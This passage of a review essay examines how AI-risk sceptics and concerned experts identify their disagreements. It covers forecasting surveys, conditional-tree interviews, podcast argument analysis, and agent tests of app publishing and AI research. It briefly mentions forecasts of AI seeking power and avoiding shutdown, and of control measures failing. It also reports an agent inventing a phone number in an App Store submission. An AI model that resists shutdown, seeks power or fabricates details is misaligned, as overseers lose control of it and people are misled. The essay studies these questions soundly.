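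A person could list most of the other camp's arguments correctly and still miss this. But the evidence is thin, because the survey answer quoted for this argument came from only one concerned participant. At least one sceptic had also heard the argument directly, when Wesley told Blake on a call that humans survive in very few possible futures. McQueen and Müller's template would have tested understanding better, because it requires a critic to defend the opposing theory while that theory's advocate corrects mistakes.

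### The next thousand years

One participant suggested a survey on a wider range of outcomes, which produced the closest agreement in the project. Staff asked about "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The median probability of it arriving by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The two groups also gave similar probabilities of serious harm from AI over the next thousand years, though they differed widely on when it might happen.

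| When serious harm from AI occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

The last row implies that the concerned group saw a 40% chance of serious harm and the sceptics a 30% chance. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours made the sceptics' long-term worry the main idea of *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), written after an interview with Karger.

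The two groups may agree less than they appear to from these totals, because "serious harm" includes extinction, the loss of half the population, and a world where people survive but rate their lives below 4 out of 10 in the median country. (The actual median for 2020 to 2022 was about 5.7.) Staff asked about each outcome separately for the period before 2100. The median probability of AI intentionally causing extinction was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the sceptics. But the sceptics were more pessimistic about human misuse of AI making life miserable, at 4% against 2%.

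For later centuries, staff asked only about all the harms combined, so nobody can tell how much of the sceptics' 20% after 2200 refers to extinction. If the sceptics expected the same mixture of harms as before 2100, extinction would be a small part of that figure, and the two camps would agree on the total but disagree about which harms make it up.

The two groups also gave very different dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, and three sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics' late dates are puzzling if powerful AI arrives by 2100, so staff held follow-up calls with three sceptics. They said that a few important tasks may need humans for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that machines may take much longer to match people physically than mentally. Society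 might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median probability given to that outcome was 20.4% among the sceptics and 4% in the concerned group.

"Sceptic" is a slightly misleading label for some of these people. Several considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and Gus said that for the sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. For someone with that view, the disagreement about probabilities would have little effect on policy.

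### Differences in worldview

Rosenberg and colleagues think that part of the disagreement has little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future tend to be wrong. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, especially large mammals, when a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everybody, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to expect humanity to live safely alongside something smarter.

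According to the researchers, the concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed whether this is a real difference in worldview. One said it was real only if the concerned group reasoned this way about other subjects too. If they made an exception for AI, it might be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another suggested that the difference might follow from which side a person is on, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. A third accepted this but thought it didn't justify the concerned group's reasoning, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and the one about AI risk had failed to persuade a group of good forecasters.

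The project can't settle this, since nearly all its discussion concerned AI. A few of the ten-minute questions weren't directly about AI, and the answers were mixed. The concerned group's median forecast for a declared war between major powers lasting at least a year before 2030 was 11.5%, against 2% for the sceptics. The concerned group may expect dramatic events in general, but some of its members may also expect such a war because of AI. The medians for an armed conflict between China and Taiwan were much closer, at 30% and 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues list as an open question whether the same difference in reasoning would appear in other debates.

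### Problems with the design

Staff chose participants because they disagreed, and preferred people who could explain their views well. This is a sensible way to find cruxes, but people with well-developed positions may be the hardest to persuade, so the small changes are weak evidence of how an undecided expert would react. With only eleven people on each side, a couple of participants can shift a median. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that members of each group disagreed a great deal with one another, and that the study may have been measuring many sets of views instead of two.

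Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, while every concerned participant was a domain expert, so an apparent disagreement about AI could come from differences in training or personality. The researchers noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Both explanations are guesses, because the participants did not take a personality test.

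Open Philanthropy paid for the project, recommended or approved the concerned experts, suggested the sceptics' reading and supplied one of the speakers. A panel of its researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe, though half of the panel would come from its work on global health. The project's researchers defend the recruitment by saying that critics of the 2022 tournament had complained about a lack of experts who could make a compelling case for AI risk. Asking an organisation that works on the subject is an obvious way to find such experts. Still, the sceptics had no comparable organisation to nominate experts for their side or suggest reading for the concerned group.

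The unequal hours make this imbalance worse. Staff asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid for up to ten. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, the most the institute would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31, not far above the minimum of 24. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the extra reading and question sessions, and partly to sceptics choosing to spend longer on their forecasts. The sceptics' hours make it hard to argue that they stayed sceptical because they hadn't engaged with the case for concern. It is less clear that the concerned experts engaged as deeply with the case against, so the project is a weaker test of the complaint that experts spend too much time with like-minded people.

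The project's timing makes the concerned group's shift harder to interpret. GPT-4 was new, governments were starting to respond, and near the end of the project many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that several participants changed their forecasts because of these events. They also note that concerned participants often said particular AI policies would barely change their minds, yet some changed their minds substantially when policymakers began to pay attention. This casts some doubt on conditional forecasts, which rely on people knowing how they would react.

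A comparison group would have helped with the timing and with the larger question of whether joint question-writing had any effect. The institute could have given another 22 people the same reading and calls, but had them answer questions written by staff alone. Both groups would have lived through the same news, so a difference in how far their forecasts moved would have been evidence about the joint writing. The 2022 tournament can't serve as the comparison because it had different participants, incentives and topics, and took place before GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues do not list the missing comparison group among the study's limitations, but they do propose repeating the project on a different topic where people disagree just as much, and trying smaller groups that meet in person and work together for longer.

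*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* gives a rough benchmark from other adversarial collaborations, in which about 34% of participating scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and about 41% said it was complicated. In the 2023 project, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts for reasons other than correcting a typing error. But many of the changes were tiny and several had nothing to do with the other side's arguments, so the number of participants who changed their forecasts is a poor measure of persuasion.

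## Questions drawn from separate interviews and from recorded debates

Researchers can also look for cruxes without bringing the two camps together, either by interviewing each expert alone and writing the questions themselves or by working from what people have already said in public. The Forecasting Research Institute tried interviews between May 2022 and October 2023, in a project that overlapped with its collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Conditional Trees* and test whether it produced better questions than those already popular on forecasting websites.

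### An hour with each expert

The institute's staff interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They wanted both people who thought the risk was low and people who thought it was high, but they started from their funder's recommendations and their own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. To offset this, staff chose superforecasters with estimates under 10%. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause extinction by 2100, as the 2022 tournament had defined it, which is narrower than the existential catastrophe in the 2023 collaboration.

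Each interview lasted about an hour and went roughly like this:

1. The interviewer explains what a conditional tree is, and mentions a $1,000 prize for interviewees who inspire one of the most valuable questions.
2. The interviewee gives a probability for U. The interviewer doesn't ask for reasons but does press for a single number.
3. They talk briefly about what is driving the risk and choose dates for the tree, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070.
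4. The interviewee spends five to ten minutes thinking of events that could happen by the earliest date and would greatly raise their probability for U. Each event has to be at least 10% likely.
5. The interviewer reads the list back. The interviewee picks the best event, or joins several with "and" or "or", then adds detail and gives P(U|C).
6. They repeat steps 4 and 5 for the later dates, looking for stronger and stronger signs of danger.
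7. The interviewer asks whose views the interviewee disagrees with but respects.

Several experts said the interview format made them think about the subject in a new way. McCaslin and colleagues remark that those who wouldn't stick to it were mostly older professors. Interviewees also tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events. Staff mostly didn't ask how probable each event was, and later regretted it.

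### From an interview to a forecasting question

The interviews produced 75 questions, though staff never finished the resolution criteria for some. One interviewee had imagined a "warning shot" in which AI systems take away many people's control over some part of their lives, as a government blacklist might, and the response is inadequate. Staff turned this into a question that resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems do any one of five things in some country, such as stopping 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or keeping 3% of residents from travelling for three months.

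Seven superforecasters later filled in a full tree for four of the questions. Their average probability of extinction from AI by 2100 started at 0.94%. Two events happen on one branch of the tree. By 2030, a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists concludes that somebody could create a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction within 70 years, and a good share of them think it would cost less than $5 million. By 2050, AI systems cause more than a million deaths that nobody in charge intended, and experts judge that the world has done almost nothing to prevent a repeat. The superforecasters put the chance of both events at 2.82%. If both happen, their probability of extinction rises to 6.21%, or 6.6 times where it started. If neither happens, it falls to about half the starting figure.

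Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives about 0.18%, so this branch accounts for almost a fifth of the total risk but less than 3% of possible futures. The starting figure wasn't very stable, however. The average was 0.25% in July 2023, but by the tree survey in early 2024 one superforecaster had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two may have been reacting to events, or that thinking through the scenarios may have changed their minds.

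### Whether the questions were more informative

To find out whether the interviews were worthwhile, staff compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eight superforecasters, who had all taken part in the 2023 collaboration and all put the risk of extinction below 1%, spent about 20 minutes scoring each question. They used a measure called percent of maximum (POM), which is the share of a person's uncertainty about U that they can expect the answer to remove.

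Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to resolve by about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, and a gap that large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the statistical support was weaker (p = 0.10). The superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing about extinction from whether a language model beats a top grandmaster at chess or whether AI can make a full-length film. The highest-scoring platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, scored only 0.28%.

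With eight scorers, one person can have a large effect on an average. The question about AI taking away people's control scored 3.55%, but one superforecaster gave it 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The outlier thought the event had only a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so half of the extinction risk in this person's forecast came from futures where the event happened. Four of the others either didn't change their forecast or lowered it. One strong opinion also accounted for the million-deaths question's top score of 6.34%. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the 2030 interview questions would still be about six times as informative without the 25% answer. The ranking within the set is much less certain, because none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

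The way staff chose the questions for the comparison is a bigger problem. They used a first round of one-minute forecasts from the same superforecasters to help pick the interview questions, but picked the platform questions mainly for popularity. As a check, they also included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the first round, which scored 0.02% and 0.26%, much like the platform questions. The interview questions' advantage may therefore have come partly from choosing the best of 75. Staff could have screened the 265 platform questions they had collected in the same way.

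McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platforms don't set out to find informative questions, so it isn't surprising that a deliberate search does better. But the interviews also turned up topics that the platforms rarely covered. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topic labels in the interview set and 7% in the platform set, while alignment made up 20% and 12%. One staff member compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the platform questions and thought only two were already mostly covered.

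### What the two camps valued

Eleven concerned experts also scored some of the questions. They had less time, so each answered only a few, and no question had more than six answers from them.

| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a million deaths and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI takes away many people's control over part of their lives, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
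| Developers try to shut down an AI that has sought power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

(Average percent of maximum.)

The superforecasters' top two questions and the experts' top question seem to have come from the same interview, judging by the codes staff gave them. This is a reason to interview many people, since staff couldn't have known in advance which interview would be so useful.

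Staff were also poor at guessing which questions the concerned experts would find informative. In the first round, five colleagues who knew that camp well ranked the questions on its behalf. For the 2030 questions, their rankings correlated negatively and strongly with the experts' later scores, and one of the two questions drawn at random from the bottom half received the experts' second-highest score. If people who work closely with a camp can't predict which questions its members will value, it seems unwise to choose the questions without those members.

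McCaslin and colleagues report that, as in the 2023 collaboration, the less worried participants preferred questions about concrete harm, while the more worried ones were more likely to value questions about advanced capabilities or alignment. The million-deaths question also resembles the 2023 question about two disasters of increasing size, and the question about an AI that seeks power has much in common with the METR question about AI systems that can acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Economic growth and government policy, the other two subjects that got the longer treatment in 2023, had no close counterpart among the highest-scoring interview questions.

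This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the same institute worded both sets of questions and the eight superforecasters took part in both projects. The two projects also had different ultimate questions. The interviews did take much less of the experts' time, only about an hour each. They saved the institute less work, and McCaslin and colleagues call the method labour-intensive. They recommend shorter interviews that yield only one or two questions each.

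### Extracting the arguments from podcasts

Using existing recordings takes none of the experts' time. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, between April 2018 and March 2026. Because the recordings are interviews rather than debates, most of the people whose arguments the paper compares never answered one another.

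Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised each guest's views on AI risk and broke them down into conclusions and their supporting premises. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their work and produced the final version. The models sorted premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgements. They also added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but hadn't stated.

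The models then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. They counted a pair as a disagreement if one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions, which was true of 82%. For each disagreement, they looked for conflicting premises and checked whether settling one conflict would also settle another. Koçak and colleagues use *root* to mean a conflict that doesn't depend on any other.

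One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safer by improving the design over decades, while Yampolskiy compared safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Neither man thought human extinction would be acceptable, but the models identified seven conflicts between them, three of them root disagreements: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the usual pattern of inventing countermeasures applies when there is no second chance.

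The whole set of existential-risk pairs showed a similar pattern:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers talked a lot about current facts but disagreed about them relatively little. They disagreed more about how AI would behave and what would happen next. In conversations about AI companions, disagreements were more often about what people value and what counts as a real relationship, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

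Koçak and colleagues describe the dispute over existential risk as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something engineers design and can therefore control, while pessimists see a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. Twelve pessimists argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans. Some optimists said that AI would lack the drives that evolution gave to living things, because people design it. But the models only grouped arguments within each side. Koçak and colleagues matched the two sides by hand and chose the description themselves, and it doesn't fit every argument. Ten speakers made one of the main optimistic arguments, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Someone could believe that and still think such a system would be uncontrollable.

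To check the extraction, two doctoral students identified the arguments in 30 of the summaries themselves, then reviewed the models' output. They had some reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning in the November 2025 output, and noticed missing arguments. After changes to the method, both fully accepted 196 of 200 chains in the June 2026 output and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary. But the students used the same 30 summaries both times, and they didn't review the later steps, in which the models were used to identify who disagreed and why.

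Koçak and colleagues point out that Rosenberg and colleagues also found little sign of a moral conflict behind disagreements about existential risk, and argue that their own method lets an observer learn much of what an adversarial collaboration would reveal about these disagreements, without access to the people involved. That seems right about the kinds of disagreement. But the podcast guests didn't give conditional forecasts, so the analysis can't show which event in the next few years would change LeCun's mind, or by how much.

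### Wording that the other side never approved

Both methods can include people who would never join a joint project. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both be included without agreeing to work together. Recordings made over eight years preserve views that people held before the study existed. In a private interview, an expert can suggest an odd question without having to defend it to an opponent. A group of 22 people trying to agree on a shortlist might well have dropped the idea about AI systems and blacklists.

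The question about aligned AGI shows what can go wrong when opponents don't check the wording. The concerned experts thought extinction was about 1.5 times as likely if no aligned AGI existed by 2070, while the superforecasters' average was 0.8 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the absence of aligned AGI to mean that there was probably no AGI of any kind, which would be reassuring. The question resolves yes whether there is no AGI or only unaligned AGI. A sceptic and a concerned expert writing it together would quite likely have noticed this ambiguity and asked separately whether AGI exists and whether it is aligned.

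The choice of judges is another problem. One question depends on whether Joe Carlsmith, who has written about the dangers of AI that plans strategically, is at least 90% confident that a system meeting his own definition exists. Another asks a panel nominated by the 2022 leadership of Open Philanthropy whether alignment looks difficult. These are sensible ways to capture what a concerned interviewee meant, but a sceptic might learn from the answers only what concerned people think.

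A different objection came from a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, who was surprised that experts thought a warning shot would make extinction so much more likely, because it might also frighten governments and companies into acting. The interviewee who suggested the question about people losing control had dealt with this by specifying that the response would be insufficient. Staff left that condition out of the final version, even though it made the event clearly bad news and they kept a similar one in the million-deaths question. They had a template for weighing different wordings, and part of their aim was to simplify questions and avoid very unlikely combinations of events.

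The podcast guests had even less say. For 76% of the conclusions, the models supplied at least one premise the speaker hadn't stated, on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. A guest might reject such a premise or say it was never part of the argument. The conflicts the models identify also need a lot more work before anyone can forecast them. It is reasonable to say that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI will improve "gradually enough" for safety to keep pace, but they would still have to agree on what counts as gradual.

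## Rival authors who wrote shared statements and tests in 2025 and 2026

Two accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025 and soon came to represent the two sides of the debate. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve very fast. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay arguing that AI will change the world about as gradually as electricity did. In November, three of the scenario's five authors (Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland) and the essay's two authors (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan) published eleven statements they could all accept, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The rivals had to agree on the wording themselves, while participants in the 2023 collaboration mostly left the wording to staff, but they wrote statements rather than forecasting questions.

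AI 2027 predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, possibly producing superintelligence and swarms of machines that harvest the sun's energy. It predicts that progress will be continuous but will speed up dramatically once AI systems automate AI research.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect steady economic growth instead. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a technology, not when a laboratory develops it. Deployment has to wait for useful products, for people to learn to use them, and for organisations and laws to change. In the joint article, they accept that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. People would still have plenty to do, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

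### A failed search for disagreements

The article grew out of a workshop on automating AI research that CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. Kapoor, Larsen and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent two days there looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft from his conversations with both sides, and the others revised it until they thought it represented their views.

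They did disagree about what present events meant. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop's report by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes two reactions to the growing use of AI inside AI companies. Some observers see it as a sign that fully automated research is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. A forecasting question about how much AI companies will use AI can't settle that disagreement if both sides expect the same answer.

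Five of the things the authors agreed on come with a date or a condition:

| What both sides accept | Date or condition |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology | Before strong AGI |
| Strong AGI would not be a normal technology | If someone develops and deploys it in the next decade |
| AI may match or beat experts on the benchmarks in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports | By 2027 or 2028 |
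| Strong AGI will probably not have arrived, and people will still do most jobs | Early 2029 |
| AI may still be unreliable at simple tasks, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website | End of 2029 |

The other statements have no deadline. The authors agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet and that alignment is unsolved. They want more transparency from developers, independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They think that AI spreading through the economy is generally good, and that a secret, rapid increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

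### What the qualifiers allowed

The first statement covers only the period before strong AGI, which the authors define as AI that can learn, adapt, act independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, so that it does virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. Both sides expect that until then, people will move to other tasks when AI automates theirs, industries will adopt AI slowly, and automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck. However, the AI 2027 authors add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

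The two sides disagree about what comes next. AI 2027 expects automated research to lead quickly to systems that matter more than any earlier technology. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone will build strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling up language models. They think it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. But they accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". This is the closest the article comes to an adversarial collaboration, in which each side says beforehand what would change its mind. The AI 2027 side names no result that would count as clearly against its own view, though it thinks automated AI research and superintelligence are more likely than not within the decade.

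Both sides accept that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, but they differ in how readily they accept it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept it easily because they don't expect strong AGI any time soon. The AI 2027 authors accept it "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, all two to four years later than when they published the scenario. The shared statement therefore contains a forecasting question that could separate the two sides sharply if strong AGI did arrive before 2029. Suppose, for illustration, that one side puts the chance of this at 40% and the other at 1%. Its arrival would then be 40 times as probable on the first view as on the second. If it doesn't arrive, an undecided observer should multiply the odds in favour of the first view by only about 0.6.

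The benchmark statement is weaker still, because the authors say only that saturation is *possible* by 2027 or 2028, which no result could prove wrong. They also disagree about what saturation would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think the tests are poor measures of real work, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The AI 2027 authors agree that scores overstate usefulness, but think the gap between the two is smaller. They regard some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development, including RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering.

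The statement on critical systems is similarly restricted to current AI. Both sides oppose giving it autonomous control over things like nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions, but the AI 2027 authors think it might make sense to hand over important responsibilities later, once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are safe. Both sides also want ways of controlling AI that would work even if nobody solves alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their newsletter that such control doesn't seem particularly hard, while the AI 2027 authors expect it to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A government could act on the shared recommendation now without deciding who is right.

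The vague wording may partly reflect a dispute about probabilities themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan argue, in a passage of the essay that the AI 2027 authors' organisation quotes, that probabilities of AI risk have no meaningful foundation because there are no similar past events or precise models. Tetlock and Taleb's attempted collaboration collapsed partly over a similar objection. These rivals could still write together because they used words like "probably" and "possible", but those words made several of the statements hard to test.

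### Whether there is a middle ground

Earlier in 2025, the two sides had explained why they found agreement difficult. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, called its biggest disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan "paradigmatic". It expected that within two to ten years AI would enter a loop of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It thought the resulting models would be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. The group also disputed six claims in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it.

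In arguing about how fast AI spreads, the two sides read the same figures differently. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan stressed in their essay that this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, because most people used it infrequently. AI Futures Project replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, since one short session could shape a government's tariff policy. It also cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals have been slow to adopt official prediction tools. Kapoor and Narayanan drew their evidence largely from cautious institutions, while AI Futures Project assumed that the most aggressive adopters would set the pace. Two sides writing a question about adoption would first have to decide whether to count users, hours, money or important decisions.

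Kapoor and Narayanan answered on AI as Normal Technology that a middle ground is surprisingly hard to find. They consider both positions coherent worldviews based on different ideas of how technology affects society, so combining parts of each may lead to contradictions. They say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about everything at once. They also object that the other side keeps asking for scenarios of 2035 or 2045, an exercise they think makes sense only within the other side's worldview.

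Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that there was no particular reason for evolution to have made people as good as possible at forecasting, so there was probably some room for improvement, though perhaps not much. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that they had never thought of human ability as fixed by biology, since people also use tools, including AI. Their original prediction compared AI with "trained humans (particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools)". Anyone who turns it into a forecasting question has to specify which tools the humans may use, and that choice could reverse the answer.

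Kapoor and Narayanan also think the other side misidentifies the cruxes. Alexander was surprised that their essay said so little about recursive self-improvement, which is central to his own view. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that better technical design won't remove obstacles outside the AI system. For the same reason, they said that disappointment with GPT-5 shouldn't make readers more sympathetic to their essay, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. In effect, they treat a typical product release as almost no evidence for or against their view (a likelihood ratio of about 1). A list of cruxes made up of AI capabilities would therefore be nearly useless for testing that view, even if the AI 2027 authors learned a lot from it.

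This seems to overstate how incompatible the two sides are. The joint article quotes Kapoor and Narayanan's admission that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Recursive self-improvement would give them some reason to change their minds, though it isn't their main crux. A reader who commented on the article asked the AI 2027 authors whether it would be enough for the acceleration they expect if AI automated 60 to 70% of research tasks, including coding and running experiments, but people still supplied the creative ideas. This intermediate case is useful because the two sides could see the same partial success and still disagree about what follows.

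Both sides also had practical reasons to cooperate. AI Futures Project described Kapoor and Narayanan as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", and many of the two sides' policy proposals overlapped. Kapoor and Narayanan had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations in the previous year and preferred them to written rebuttals, because participants can ask basic questions before an edited version appears. In the joint article, the authors promised to keep working on metrics that would distinguish the two futures before either arrives.

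RAND, an American research organisation, looked for shared goals in the polarised debate. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way for humans and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful agency, and a global security arrangement stable enough to let them build that coexistence. In a short introduction to a Chinese translation, also titled *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan (2026) explains that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures that take away their capacity for self-determination. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who doubts it will ever exist could both accept these goals. That may help governments negotiate, but it would do little to show which of the two is right.

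### CRUX and the iPhone app

In April 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan began a more practical project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a group of 17 researchers from universities, government, industry and non-profit organisations. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues write in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that its members have "a range of expectations about the future of AI", but give no figures for how much those expectations differ. None of the AI 2027 authors is a member, though Kokotajlo took part in conversations that informed the project. Carlini commented on the design of the first task.

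The group runs what it calls open-world evaluations, in which an AI agent tries one long, messy task outside the usual controlled tests. People may help with incidental obstacles, such as a check for bots, and researchers then examine the agent's logs in detail. Such tests could help show how far benchmark scores overstate what AI can do in practice, a question the joint article left open. Kapoor and Narayanan designed the first task rather than writing it jointly with their opponents, and most other members offered feedback.

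Kapoor and colleagues recommend saying exactly what a test measures, because vague aims had already caused arguments. In one case, Carlini spent roughly $20,000 getting AI agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but users complained of basic faults, and people disagreed sharply about what the project had shown. The project was impressive evidence that agents could work for a long time on a well-defined task, but the compiler was less impressive as a product.

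For the first test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The team was more interested in the forms, privacy policy and review process than in the programming. The test succeeded if the app was published, and the team recorded each time a person had to step in. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

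The test cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app took only about $25. The agent spent most of the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had finished its review. It also made two mistakes. It couldn't find login details the team had already given it, so a person had to help, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. People stepped in four other times, which the team blamed on Apple's requirements or on flaws in the setup. The finished app had a sound switch that didn't work.

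A single success shows that an agent can do something, but not how reliably. The joint article had predicted that systems would continue to handle most of a routine task and then do something no competent person would do, and the invented phone number is that kind of failure. A concerned expert could point to the published app and a sceptic to the phone number. Kapoor and colleagues don't report asking members before the run to predict the outcome or to say what they would conclude from either result.

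### Agents that tried to do AI research

CRUX did collect predictions for a later test, which was much closer to the AI 2027 dispute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is becoming less accurate because the data have changed.

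The papers' authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for experiments, and six days to finish, including a one-day extension. People also fixed a software bug during the runs and asked the agents to write more clearly.

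Both papers were clear rejections. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6, and the data paper scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its choice of experiments "bizarre". In the data paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

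The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed faulty computing systems and reviewed the literature, and their early ideas resembled the original authors'. But they dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

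Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data experiment with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different agent software. The new agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes, although it found a more realistic dataset. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted that model's abilities in AI research. Two questions and a few runs aren't enough to show how agents perform across AI research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers.

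### What people predicted and how they read the logs

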